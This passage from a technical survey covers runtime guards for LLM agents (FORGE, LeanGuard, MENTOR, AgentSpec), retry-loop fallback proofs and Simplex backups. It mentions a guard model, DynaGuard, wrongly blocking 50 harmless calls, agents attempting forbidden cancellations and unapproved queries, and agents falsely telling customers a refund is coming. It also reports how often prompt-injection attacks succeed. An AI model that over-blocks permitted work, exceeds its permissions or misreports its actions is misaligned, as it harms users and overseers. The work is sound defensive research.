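#### Tasks in which FORGE denied an action

Palumbo and colleagues tested the stronger models Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on τ²-Bench. Each model attempted each of 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times with FORGE and four times without it. With FORGE, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, though Gemini's success rate was slightly lower on both.

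The next table separates the tasks in which FORGE denied at least one action from the rest. A pair is one task with one model.

| | Pairs | Success without FORGE | Success with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, at least one denial | 33 | 38.6% | 69.7% |
| Airline, no denial | 117 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Retail, at least one denial | 72 | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| Retail, no denial | 270 | 89.5% | 88.8% |

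The gains came from the tasks with denials, which suggests that the denials caused the gains. How the groups were chosen probably doesn't explain them, because the groups with denials contain exactly the tasks where agents using FORGE tried something forbidden.

Blocking can raise success partly because of how the benchmark scores runs. It mainly compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent that makes an unjustified cancellation usually fails the task. If FORGE blocks the cancellation and gives the reason, the agent can still handle the request correctly. But the score doesn't capture violations that don't affect the final database. In 17 retail runs without FORGE, the agent looked up products before identifying the customer, and 13 of these runs still received full marks.

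FORGE's feedback also worked for rules about procedure. In a system that answers questions about drug side effects, agents needed approval before they could query a US government database. Without FORGE, they made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs. With it, FORGE blocked 40 attempts, each time instructing the agent to register first. The agents registered and tried again. The final answers were correct in all 15 runs both with and without FORGE. The average run took 67 seconds with FORGE and 59 seconds without it.

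In another example, a personal assistant has to tell a manager when its owner is free without revealing why the owner is busy. If a model judge finds a private reason in the answer, the assistant tries again with a prompt that contains only the rejected answer and a description of the problem. Without the private records, the assistant can remove details but can't look up new ones. The judge may still miss a private detail, so this rule is less certain than FORGE's exact rules.

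### Suggesting a permitted call

An agent that is told it broke a rule must still find a permitted call, but LeanGuard can search for one itself. When a call has a wrong argument, LeanGuard tries up to 32 changes in order of preference and returns the first new call that Lean can prove the policy permits. The developer specifies which changes would still serve the customer's purpose.

Sankar and colleagues ran this search on stored denials after the experiments had ended. Of the 1,613 denials, 252 were due to argument values, and Lean proved a repair for 88 of them, typically in 2 milliseconds. In 64 cases, the repair was to send a refund to the original payment method. In another 18, it was to pay for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate.

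The agents never received these repairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether receiving them would have helped. In 22 cases, agents later found the same repair themselves, and they completed 16 of those tasks. They completed only 7 of the other 66. The agents that found the repairs may have been doing better anyway.

As with the `fix` action in Guardrails AI, an amount can comply with the policy and still be wrong. Changing the payment method to the original one is much safer, because the policy usually leaves only one or two correct methods.

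#### MENTOR's two shields

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) built *MENTOR*, a shield that suggests the next step while the agent is running. A group of models first translates a company manual into temporal logic and rules about tool arguments. MENTOR then solves a game between the agent and its environment, like the one for the water tank. The solution marks which tools are unsafe in each state and which help finish the task.

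MENTOR can deliver this information in two ways. The *prompt shield* blocks a bad call and returns the rule and a specific alternative. For example, if the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance between two cities, the shield returns an instruction to check that distance first. The *token shield* also acts while the model writes. It masks tokens that can lead only to unsafe tool names and raises the probability of tokens that begin a useful call. Because it masks each argument separately, it can still permit a forbidden combination, so MENTOR also checks the finished call.

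Anand and colleagues counted a task as successful only if the agent completed it correctly in all five runs. On banking tasks, Llama 3.1 8B's success rate rose from 0% to 76% with the prompt shield and to 43% with the token shield. In other tests, Llama sometimes had trouble following the written advice, and the token shield helped more. GPT-5.4 mini's success rate on office-procedure tasks rose from 62% to 77% with the prompt shield.

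In the same tests, a model-based guard called DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row by one agent without giving it useful advice. The guard wrongly required the customer's confirmation for every call, including harmless lookups. The agent had no way to satisfy this requirement and kept repeating the same three calls.

MENTOR's guidance depends on two steps that can go wrong. The translation of the manual may be wrong, although MENTOR tests it on example cases. While the agent runs, another model converts the task and some tool results into facts, and an error there gives the shield the wrong state. MENTOR also blocks the agent from finishing while required work remains, but only up to a set number of calls, which was 25 in one benchmark.

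#### Substituting an action

Some systems replace the agent's action instead of advising the agent. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small rule language in which each rule has a trigger event, a condition to check and a response. The response can stop the agent, ask the user, have the model review its plan, or carry out a different action the developer has chosen. For example, a rule could require asking the user before any bank transfer to someone outside the family.

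Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions, all hazardous actions in simulated household tasks, and all traffic violations in their driving tests. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the household rules, about 96% of the actions flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. Developers should therefore test model-written rules for missing cases before relying on them.

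Control engineers use a more systematic form of substitution for robots and vehicles. Their safety filters adjust an unsafe command so that the machine stays within safe limits. Baheri and Wei point out that these filters start from a model of how the machine moves. Speeds and steering angles can change by small amounts, so a safe command close to the original often exists. Sending an email or deleting a database usually has no such nearby alternative, so Baheri and Wei use HALT.

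### Why did agents complete less useful work?

LeanGuard's largest improvement in security came with a large loss of useful work. Sankar and colleagues tested it on DTap, a benchmark that includes ordinary tasks, direct attacks in the user's request, and indirect attacks in material the agent reads.

| | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
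| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The loss mostly reflects the permissions in the experiment. Agents could read the customer's own records and public data, but they had no permission to change anything and no way to get it, so any task that required a booking, a trade or an email was impossible.

Sankar and colleagues traced the 1,918 cases in which an agent completed an ordinary task without LeanGuard but failed with it. In 992 of them, LeanGuard first blocked the registration of a medical patient, which the rest of the task depended on. In 810, it first blocked some other change that the agent had no permission or approval to make. Another 103 cases began with a different kind of error, such as a tool whose effects LeanGuard couldn't determine, and in 13 LeanGuard blocked nothing.

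In telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, agents completed about 75% of ordinary tasks with or without LeanGuard, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. This suggests that checking calls does little harm to useful work. But the overall attack figures overstate LeanGuard's protection, because an agent that can't change anything can't make a harmful change. A realistic test would give the agent the permissions its job requires and measure both task completion and attack success.

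Palumbo and colleagues showed how much the choice of policy can matter by testing two policies in FORGE on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and a prompt that repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. The stricter policy blocked any consequential call once the agent had read untrusted content. The other policy checked where each argument came from, so it could permit a payment to a recipient the user had named, even after the agent had read an untrusted message.

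| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| FORGE, stricter policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE, policy on each argument | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The agent completed almost twice as many tasks under the second policy, with nearly the same protection. Its completion rate was still 21 percentage points lower than with no enforcement, which most companies would probably find too large a drop for everyday work. The slowdown was a smaller problem, with an average run taking 7.7 seconds instead of 5.9.

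Neither FORGE nor LeanGuard checked the agent's written answers in these tests. When the score excluded attacks whose calls FORGE had blocked, the remaining successful attacks involved only the agent's final text. In all 289 DTap episodes where an attack succeeded despite LeanGuard, the agent changed no records, and the harm was in what it wrote. A refund assistant behind either system could still tell a customer that a refund was on its way when it wasn't.

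### What is proved, measured and trusted

The four systems with formal guarantees differ most in what a developer has to take on trust.

| System | Follows from a proof or from the design | Measured in experiments | Trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baheri and Wei | A limit on the risk of harm for every agent behind the shield | Harm and completed tasks in one simulated file system | The chosen facts, the lists of outcomes, a safe stop |
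| LeanGuard | The program applies the written rules correctly | Recoveries, completed tasks, attacks | The rules, the records, the recorded approvals, complete mediation |
| FORGE | A call that the rules deny never runs | Completed tasks, attacks, delays | The rules, the event graph, the monitor's code, complete mediation |
| MENTOR | Which tools are unsafe under the translated rules | Tasks completed correctly in all five runs | The translation of the manual, the model that supplies facts |

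Only Baheri and Wei's guarantee includes a probability of harm. The other three cover only whether rules are followed, so they are only as useful as the rules. LeanGuard's proof rules out errors in how the program implements its policy, but it can't detect a mistake in the policy. If the policy contained a backward comparison like the one in OpenAI's homework check, LeanGuard would apply it as written, so the shop still has to test the policy.

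## Which fallback keeps the contract when the model keeps failing?

A retry loop can reach its fallback often. Galanti and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model failed to write a program that passed the visible tests for 77.8% of LiveCodeBench tasks when given one attempt at each, and for 38.9% when given 50. The contract argument in the first section covers only outputs that pass the check, so a developer also needs an argument for the requests where nothing passes.

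### A loop that ends needs another outcome

The retry loop in the refund assistant works like this:

```
repeat up to K times:
    ask the model for a refund
    if the validator accepts it in the current state, return it
return the fallback
```

Let s be the system's current state, including the ledger, any locks and the time. Let G(s, r) mean that returning result r in state s meets the layer's guarantee. Assume the validator has no false accepts, so G(s, x) holds whenever it accepts an output x in state s. The model may return any string.

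The first option is to remove the limit K. The loop then returns only after the validator accepts an output, so everything it returns meets the guarantee. But if the model answers every request with the same apology, the loop never returns. *Model-Driven Requirements Configuration with Three-Valued Uncertainty Scoring* (2026) raises this possibility for a system that turns written visions into requirements, so it caps the system at 150 model calls per vision. With Nemotron 3 Ultra, all 37 test cases finished well within the cap. This suggests that endless loops are uncommon with this model, but the cap is still needed to rule them out.

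With a limit of K attempts, the loop always ends, as long as each call ends. But the model can return an apology on every attempt, and then the loop has no accepted output to return.

Some requests have no valid refund. If the shop has already refunded 100 on order A17, any further positive amount breaks the cap. No function can therefore return a valid refund for every request, whatever its model or retry budget. The guarantee has to allow a second kind of result, such as "no refund, case sent to staff".

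### When does the fallback keep the guarantee?

Let F be the set of states that the system can be in after K rejections. Then the loop meets its guarantee for every model behavior if and only if

G(s, fallback(s)) holds for every state s in F.

To prove that this condition is enough, count the attempts that are left:

1. With no attempts left, the validator has rejected K outputs, so the state is in F. The loop returns the fallback, which meets the guarantee by assumption.
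2. Suppose the loop always meets its guarantee with n attempts left. With n + 1 left, it asks the model once. If the validator accepts the output, the output meets the guarantee, because there are no false accepts. If the validator rejects it, n attempts are left, and the loop meets its guarantee by the supposition.
3. Applying step 2 K times shows that the loop meets its guarantee with K attempts left, which is how it starts.

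To prove that the condition is necessary, suppose the fallback breaks the guarantee in some state s in F. By the definition of F, some series of K rejected outputs, perhaps together with other events in the shop, can lead to s. The model may return any strings, including these, so the loop can break its guarantee.

Demonic reasoning ignores failure rates, so a rarely used fallback has to be as sound as one used every day. F also depends on the budget K, because attempts take time. If the shop raises K from two to five, more payments can arrive while the loop runs, so a developer should check the fallback again.

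A better fallback can't compensate for false accepts, since the loop never reaches the fallback after accepting a bad output. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) separates false accepts from exhausted retries in jobs with several steps, each with its own retry loop. Suppose the validator rejects each attempt with probability at most ρ, and each loop accepts a wrong result with probability at most α. With N steps and R attempts per step, the chance that any step fails is at most N(ρ^R + α).

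With 20 steps, ρ = 0.3 and α = 0.1%, this bound is 3.5% at six attempts per step. If α were 0.3%, false accepts alone would contribute 6 percentage points, so no number of attempts could bring the bound below 5%.

### What else has to be true?

The proof assumes that every model call and check ends, so each needs a time limit, and a check that times out should count as a rejection. The limit also has to stop the work. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogs the design decisions in the software around an agent and tests them on Joshi's own program. In one test, the program reported that a command had exceeded its three-second limit, but the command kept running, completed its side effect, and held up the agent's turn for 45 seconds.

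Rejected attempts must also have no side effects. To save time, some programs start tool calls before the model has finished its reply. Joshi limits this to calls that only read data, because the program may still discard the reply. A call that issues a refund, for example, has to wait until the reply is complete and has passed the check.

*Soteria* (2026) describes an agent system that handles failures differently before and after a call runs. If the approval step denies a call, the system discards it and gives the model the reason. If a call runs and its result breaks the promised postcondition, the system halts, because the contract for that tool was wrong. After an execution error, the model may try again, which is safe only if an error means the call had no effect. If a shop's refund of 60 goes through but the confirmation gets lost, a second attempt pays another 60, so the shop should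 look up the first payment before trying again.

The fallback mustn't depend on unchecked model output. *Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about images and checks each reasoning step. When its retry budget runs out, it looks for an answer in the unfinished reasoning. If it finds none, it asks the model again without the checks and marks the answer with a `FALLBACK` flag. The budget ran out on 2.1% of questions in one benchmark and 4.7% in another. A flag may be enough for a person reading an answer about a photo, but an executor that issues refunds would pay an unchecked one if it ignored the flag.

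The program has to check both the accepted output and the fallback against the current state. Suppose the shop's fallback is a goodwill refund of 20, which passed the program's check when the conversation began. If an employee refunds 90 on the same order during the third attempt, the fallback would break the cap. The program therefore has to recheck the fallback while holding the lock on the order's record.

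Finally, the fallback has to work when other parts fail. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) makes this point about backup controllers for machines. If the backup runs on the same operating system as the main controller, a crash of that system stops both. Similarly, if the shop stores its staff queue in the same database as the ledger, it loses both when that database fails.

### An error gives the caller a second case to handle

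Before the developer adds a fallback, the function that gets a refund from the model has the result type `Refund`. If it can also fail with an error, its effective type is "`Refund` or error". Some functions include the possibility of failure in their declared type. For example, Verma's retry function returns `Optional[BaseModel]`, which is either a validated object or `None`.

The wider type weakens the function's guarantee. Suppose a developer has shown that the calling code works correctly for every valid refund. That proof doesn't cover what the code does with an error. The developer now has to prove two statements:

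- If the function returns a valid refund, the caller meets its own guarantee.
- If the function returns an error, the caller meets its own guarantee.

For example, the calling code might pay the refund and then email the customer that the money is on its way. If a general error handler catches the failure and continues with the next line, no money moves and the cap holds, but the customer still gets the email, which is now false. Another caller might treat the error as a temporary network fault and call the function again, which starts a new retry budget.

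Raising an exception is usually safer than returning `None`, because an unhandled exception stops the program, whereas a caller can easily pass `None` on to code that treats a missing refund as a completed one. But some part of the program still has to turn the error into something acceptable for the customer, and the proof has to cover that part too.

### Ten fallbacks for one refund

Suppose the customer demands 1,000 for the lamp and the validator has rejected every proposal. The guarantee allows either a refund that meets assumption A from the first section or a result marked "no refund", in which case no money moves. This table shows when each fallback keeps that guarantee.

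| Fallback | What happens | Does it keep the guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The caller gets an exception | Yes, if the caller handles it correctly |
| Empty result | The caller gets `None` | Yes, if the caller treats it as "no refund" |
| HALT | The run ends and a person takes over | Yes, if stopping is safe in every state in F |
| Fixed default | The caller gets a preset result | "No refund" does; a preset refund of 20 fails once the order has had more than 80 back |
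| Last accepted value | The executor gets an earlier refund again | **No**: the shop may pay twice |
| Automatic repair | The program changes 1,000 to 100 | Only if the new refund passes the check, and the amount may still be wrong |
| Second model | Another model proposes a refund | Only if the refund passes the same check, and the loop still needs a final fallback |
| Human decision | The case goes to the staff queue | Yes, if filing the case works and any refund from staff passes the exact checks |
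| Best invalid output | The executor gets the proposal that breaks the fewest rules | **No** |
| Letting it through | The executor gets the refund of 1,000 | **No** |

For refunds, "no refund, case sent to staff" is probably the best fallback. It is valid whatever the ledger contains, and the program doesn't have to guess an amount.

#### Earlier values and repairs

The "last accepted value" doesn't always meet every requirement. *Post-SQLFix* (2026) repairs model-written database queries and accepts a new version only if it breaks fewer rules than the previous one. When the attempts run out, it returns the last version it accepted, which may still break some rules. The paper proves that the loop ends however the model behaves, but states that this doesn't guarantee a successful repair. A program that runs the returned query still has to check that no violations remain.

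An automatic repair is safest when only one correction is possible. Joshi lets a program fix a malformed call only if the call can be read in exactly one way. Handschuh and colleagues allow a correction without another model call only if trusted facts imply it, and they won't even convert the German "ja" to "yes". By these standards, the shop can correct a wrong payment method from the ledger, but it can't change 1,000 to 100.

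#### A second model

Suppose the first model gets two attempts and a second model gets two more. If both send their outputs through the same validator, this is one loop with a limit of four attempts. The proof didn't assume the same model answers every time, so it still applies, and the loop still needs a fallback after the fourth rejection.

But if the second model's reply goes straight to the executor, the shop is again relying on unchecked model output, even if the second model is larger or usually right.

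A second model makes the final fallback rarer only if it succeeds on requests where the first one fails. *GURU* (2026), on automating safety-critical engineering work, cites experience with digital control systems in nuclear plants. The main concern there about simultaneous failures is a software fault shared by identical copies, and the established defense is to use different designs. Another copy of the same model may help when a server is down, but it will often fail on the same difficult requests.

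#### Human decisions

Ray's enforcement theorem can include a human decision only if the person never approves an action that breaks the policy, and employees sometimes do. So the shop's executor should check the cap and payment method on every refund, including those from staff, so that an employee who types 600 instead of 60 gets an error.

#### When a check gives no answer

Handschuh and colleagues describe a pattern they call the *fail-safe union*, which combines several checks, some of which may not respond. For payments, each check returns "release", "hold" or "block", from least to most strict, and the strictest verdict applies. If a model doesn't answer or returns something unreadable, its verdict counts as "hold".

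The reported results come from a hackathon entry that treated silence as "hold" on 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which should not have been paid. The model alone paid 178 of these, code checks alone paid 89, and the combination paid none. However, the combination also held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. In an earlier blind test, before the team added more checks, the combination paid 29 of 600 bad invoices. These figures don't separate the effect of treating silence as "hold" from the effect of combining checks.

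If the model's provider is down for a day, this rule holds every payment. A company that can't accept that delay could use the code checks alone during an outage and record that the model was unavailable. This would reduce delays but let more bad payments through, so the company could guarantee only what the code checks cover.

### When doing nothing is unsafe

Most of the sound fallbacks in the table take no action and pass the case on. Handschuh and colleagues warn against using their pattern when the stricter outcome is itself harmful, such as withholding an emergency call.

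Doing nothing can be a harmful fallback when a task is half finished, even an ordinary one. Suppose a customer asked for a replacement lamp and now wants the money back instead. The assistant cancels the replacement, then fails to produce a valid refund. If the program stops there, the customer gets neither a replacement nor a refund.

Baheri and Wei assume that HALT is always safe unless harm has already occurred. That seems reasonable for an agent that edits files, but a developer should check it for each task. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes safe stopping as a goal that the system may need several actions to reach, rather than merely suppressing the current action.

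Ray warns that the enforcement theorem, which counts a blocked action as a *no-op* without outside effects, leaves out the delay, what the agent sees and remembers, any retries, and changes to counters. Each of these can matter in the shop:

- Each blocked proposal costs a few seconds, and the customer may leave or the lock may expire.
- The agent reads the refusal and may propose something worse.
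- A retry sends another request to the ledger, which may already be overloaded.
- If three failed identity checks lock an account, the third rejection affects the customer even though no money moves.

In such cases, the model of the system should include blocking as an action with its own consequences. A developer can then ask whether those consequences are acceptable in every state in F.

### Backups that take over in time

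Some machines can't stop at all, or take several seconds to stop. Engineers handle this with the *Simplex architecture*, which *GURU* traces to Sha (2001). An advanced but unverified controller normally runs the machine, with a simpler, verified controller as backup. A *decision module* switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state the backup couldn't recover from.

*Runtime assurance* is a broader term for systems that monitor an unverified controller and override it when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a tight turn. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000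 feet above the ground.

#### Allowed and recoverable states

A state is *allowed* if it breaks no rule at the moment. It is *recoverable* if the backup can keep the machine in allowed states from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car going 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It hasn't hit anything, so the state is allowed, but no brake can prevent the crash.

If the car can slow down at a constant rate a, and the wall is at distance d, its highest recoverable speed is

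v = √(2ad).

With hard braking of 8 meters per second squared, the car can stop within two feet only if it is going about 7 miles per hour or slower. At 100 miles per hour, it would have to start braking about 125 meters before the wall.

A retry layer normally switches to its fallback after a fixed number of failures, but a Simplex system switches based on the machine's state. In the car, the backup may have to take over before the first retry. This suggests that when waiting is dangerous, a retry loop should also check before each attempt whether the fallback would still work afterward.

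#### Model predictive shielding

The shields described earlier compute all winning states in advance. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, avoids this by checking only the state the machine is about to enter. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It simulates the action that the learned controller proposes.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup for up to N steps.
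3. If the backup reaches a state in which it can keep the machine safe indefinitely, without breaking a rule on the way, the program carries out the proposed action.
4. Otherwise it carries out the backup's action. It does the same if the simulation runs out of time.

For a walking robot, the learned controller might make the robot run as fast as possible, while the backup brings it to a stop and keeps it upright. The learned controller can take over again as soon as the robot is slow enough.

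The proof resembles the one for the retry loop. The machine starts in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the backup can keep it safe. At each step it either enters a state that the simulation has shown to be recoverable or follows the backup to another recoverable state. It therefore always stays in recoverable states, whatever the learned controller proposes.

This method can be stricter than a shield based on the winning region. It checks only one backup, so it may reject an action even if some other sequence of moves would have been safe afterward. It also requires an accurate model of how the machine moves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a model learned from data, so its guarantee holds only with high probability.

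#### An unverified backup

The backup doesn't always have to be verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) lets an unverified program propose a complete backup plan at every step, starting with the advanced controller's proposed action. The decision module checks whether following the whole plan, and then repeating its last command forever, would keep the machine safe. If so, the new plan replaces the stored one. If not, or if the check takes too long, the machine continues with the stored plan.

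This is a sound version of the "last accepted value" fallback. The decision module checked the stored plan for all future steps, so it is still valid when the machine needs it. The check on an accepted refund, however, covered only the moment when the shop paid it.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the two unverified controllers propose, provided the decision module is correct and starts with a safe plan. In one simulation, 15 aircraft had to cross a circle at the same time. When neural networks controlled them directly, two collided. With the decision module, all 15 crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

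The shop could use the same idea for the replacement lamp. Before the assistant cancels the replacement, the program prepares a command to restore it and checks that the command will work. If no valid refund follows, the program runs the command. The shop must keep a lamp reserved until the refund goes out so that the command remains valid.

#### When should a backup stay off?

A backup can do harm if it takes over in the wrong state. The F-16 system must not pull up during landing or aerial refueling, when the jet is too slow for the maneuver, or when a supporting sensor has failed. Hobbs and colleagues report that the developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. This ranking helped pilots accept the system, and one pilot said a single false alarm would probably make pilots switch it off.

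To choose the moment for the takeover, researchers had test pilots fly toward the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They used these flights to set the limit at 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to pull up. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so a takeover after that limit doesn't interfere.

#### When one fallback requires another

If a system has several components, their fallbacks have to work together. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a rover that must never run out of power. When the battery is low, the planning component switches to its backup, which sends the rover back to the last charging station. This works only if the return trip uses no more energy than the trip out. The navigation component's backup guarantees this but its advanced controller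 doesn't, so navigation has to switch to its backup when planning does.

Phan and colleagues call this *coordinated switching*. They require that the backups together guarantee safety, in case every component has to switch at once. In the shop, one model might propose refunds while another writes to the customer. When the refund loop stops retrying and sends the case to staff, the program should also replace the second model's message with a fixed text, because that message may promise a refund.

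### How many attempts fit before the deadline?

Suppose the shop has to answer within 10 seconds. A model call, including the check, takes at most 3 seconds, and filing the case with staff takes at most 2. With k attempts, the worst case takes 3k + 2 seconds, so

3k + 2 ≤ 10.

Two attempts fit, and the answer is ready within 8 seconds. A third attempt could end at 9 seconds, and the fallback would then finish at 11. The calculation must use enforced time limits rather than averages. If calls average 3 seconds but sometimes take 8, even two attempts may be too many.

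The program can use the time better if it checks the clock before each attempt. It may start another one only if

time elapsed + longest attempt + longest fallback ≤ deadline.

In the example, the last attempt can start 5 seconds in. If the first five attempts each fail after one second, the program can make six attempts, starting at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds. Even if the sixth takes the full 3 seconds, the fallback finishes on time.

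Simplex systems often use the same kind of margin for physical states. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a common method is to shrink the recoverable region by the distance the system could move in one time step. The decision module switches to the backup as soon as the state leaves the smaller region.

#### Nested budgets multiply

Programs often nest retry loops. A network library may retry failed requests, a validation loop may retry rejected replies, and the calling code may retry the whole operation. If these loops allow a, b and c attempts, one operation can send up to a × b × c requests to the model.

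Joshi found this problem in their own program. The code that sends requests tries three times, and the surrounding loop repeats this for six rounds, so one failure can cause 18 requests. Adding a validation loop with three attempts around it could raise the total to 54. At 3 seconds each, these would take 162 seconds, not counting waits between rounds.

Some retry loops multiply the number of attempts by design. Post-SQLFix allows a fixed number of attempts after each improvement, so a query with four violations and a limit of three can require 12 model calls. With separate budgets, the limits can add up instead of multiplying. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) describes a program that generates training data for agents, with one budget for replies in the wrong format and another for replies that a model judge rejects. The program stops when either budget runs out, so with three attempts in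 each, it stops after at most five failed replies.

The simplest remedy is to set one deadline for the whole request and pass the remaining time to every loop inside it. Each loop then stops when its own budget or the shared time runs out. Joshi also recommends that no part of the program retry a failure another part has already retried, but the program Joshi tested still breaks this rule.

Having more than one limit can also confuse the person who is waiting. During one simulated overload, Joshi's program showed a ten-minute deadline on the screen, but the limit on rounds ended the attempts after about 260 seconds. The program should show whichever limit it will reach first.

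## Can the system also guarantee that work gets done?

The refund assistant could meet every guarantee in the last section without paying any refunds, because the contract allows the program to send every case to staff.

Suppose the shop wants the stronger guarantee that every customer with a valid claim gets a refund without waiting for staff. Under demonic nondeterminism, the model may return an apology on every attempt. A retry loop with no limit then never ends, and a loop with a limit refunds the customer only if its fallback issues the refund.

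A retry layer can guarantee completion only if its fallback can do the task without the model. A better prompt, a larger budget or a second model doesn't change this. A shield that only forbids actions can't guarantee completion either, because it can't make the model choose a useful action.

For some requests, the shop could write such a fallback. If the courier's record shows that a lamp broke in transit, ordinary code can refund its price, up to the cap. For the rest, the shop has to settle for a weaker guarantee that code can meet whatever the model returns, such as "every request gets a payment, a refusal or a place in the staff queue within 10 seconds".

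### Two assumptions about the model

To guarantee that work gets done, a developer has to assume something about the model. One common assumption is *fairness*, which means that the validator eventually accepts an output if the program keeps retrying. Under this assumption, a retry loop without a limit always ends. But a fair model may return any number of invalid outputs first, so fairness doesn't guarantee that a loop with a fixed limit will get an accepted output.

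Fairness is a liveness property, so no finite log can prove or disprove it. Support for it has to come from how the program picks tokens. If the program samples from the whole vocabulary and sends the same prompt each time, every string within the length limit has some chance of appearing. A valid refund will then eventually appear with probability 1, though it may take a very large number of attempts. This argument fails at temperature zero, or if the program discards unlikely tokens before sampling, as many do.

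A retry loop can run forever even when every attempt has some chance of success. Suppose the conversation grows with each rejection and the chance of an accepted reply falls from 1/4 to 1/9, then 1/16, and so on. The probability that every attempt is rejected is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2, so half of such loops never end.

A stronger assumption rules this out, namely that the next attempt always has at least a fixed chance δ > 0 of passing, whatever has happened so far. The earlier retry formulas then become upper limits, (1 − δ)^k for the chance of k failures in a row and 1/δ for the mean number of attempts. With δ = 0.3, the chance that every attempt fails is at most about 34% for three attempts and 3% for ten.

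*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a system that writes a program and proves it correct in four stages. If each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, the system needs 4/δ attempts on average, or about 13 when δ is 0.3. All of the paper's more than 90,000 trials finished, but they were simulations that drew the number of attempts from the assumed distribution without calling a language model. The trials therefore confirm the arithmetic but don't show that any real model has such a δ.

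Logs give some evidence about δ. If 60 of 100 third attempts pass, a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from about 50% to 70%. But that is the rate for the average request, and δ has to hold for the hardest one. In the earlier example where 5% of requests could never pass, δ was zero even though 90% of first attempts passed. A team could run individual requests many times, with the real error messages, and use the lowest pass rate it finds. It would have to repeat the tests after changing the model, and the result wouldn't cover new kinds of requests.

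In a task with several steps, the developer also has to show that accepted steps bring the task closer to completion. Even a good δ doesn't guarantee this, because an accepted step may achieve nothing. For example, an agent that repeatedly looks up order A17 passes every check.

### When the rules block a repair

A system that already breaks a rule may need several steps to recover, and a strict check can block the first one. Suppose a software fault has refunded 130 on order A17 and 120 on order A18, both over the cap, and the assistant can reverse only one payment per call. The validator accepts a call only if every order is within the cap afterward. It rejects the reversal on A17 because A18 would still be over the cap, and it rejects the reversal on A18 because A17 would still be over. The repairs are in *deadlock* because each has to wait for the other, so the ledger stays wrong.

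The validator could instead accept any call that makes no violation worse. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, built a gate on this principle and tested it on a simulated electricity grid with overloaded power lines. For each call the model proposes, SiLR does the following:

1. It checks that the tool exists and that the settings are within their limits.
2. It copies the simulator and carries out the call on the copy, so a bad call never affects the live grid.
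3. It checks that no new line has become overloaded.
4. It checks that no existing overload has grown by more than a small tolerance. The new overload may be at most 1.05 times the old one, or the old one plus 0.001 if that is larger.
5. If the call passes, SiLR carries it out on the live grid. Otherwise the model proposes another, with up to three proposals per step and eight steps in all.

#### Why a single score isn't enough

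A simpler gate that accepts any call that lowers the total overload could let through calls that increase the overload on one line. If two lines are each overloaded by 10, a call that changes the overloads to 19 and 0.1 lowers the total from 20 to 19.1 but nearly doubles the overload on one line.

Zhou and colleagues prove that no other single score avoids the problem. In one state, line A is overloaded by 2, and in another, lines A and B are each overloaded by 0.9. Moving from the first state to the second adds an overloaded line, and moving back more than doubles the overload on A, so a sound gate should block both moves. But under any single score, one state does at least as well as the other, so a gate that accepts every move to an equal or better score permits at least one of these moves.

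#### Results

The main tests used Qwen3-14B and 24 multi-step scenarios. Zhou and colleagues ran three of the scenarios seven times each and, separately, all 24 five times each.

| A call passes if | Recovered, three scenarios | Recovered, all 24 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No line is overloaded afterward | 0 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| The total overload rises by at most 5% | 9 of 21 | 96 of 120 |
| No new line becomes overloaded | 20 of 21 | 113 of 120 |
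| It meets both of SiLR's conditions | 21 of 21 | 120 of 120 |

Without a gate, the model recovered in only 1 of 21 runs, so blocking bad calls also helped it find good ones. The gate based on the total often accepted an early call that reduced the overload but left the grid in a state from which the model made no further progress. A conventional planning program could still reach full recovery from one such state.

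Most of SiLR's advantage in recovery came from forbidding new overloads. Its limit on each line mattered more for safety than for recovery. In 120 test cases designed to push one line toward failure without raising suspicion elsewhere, the gate based on the total let the harmful call through 43 times, the gate that only forbade new overloads did so 11 times, and SiLR never did.

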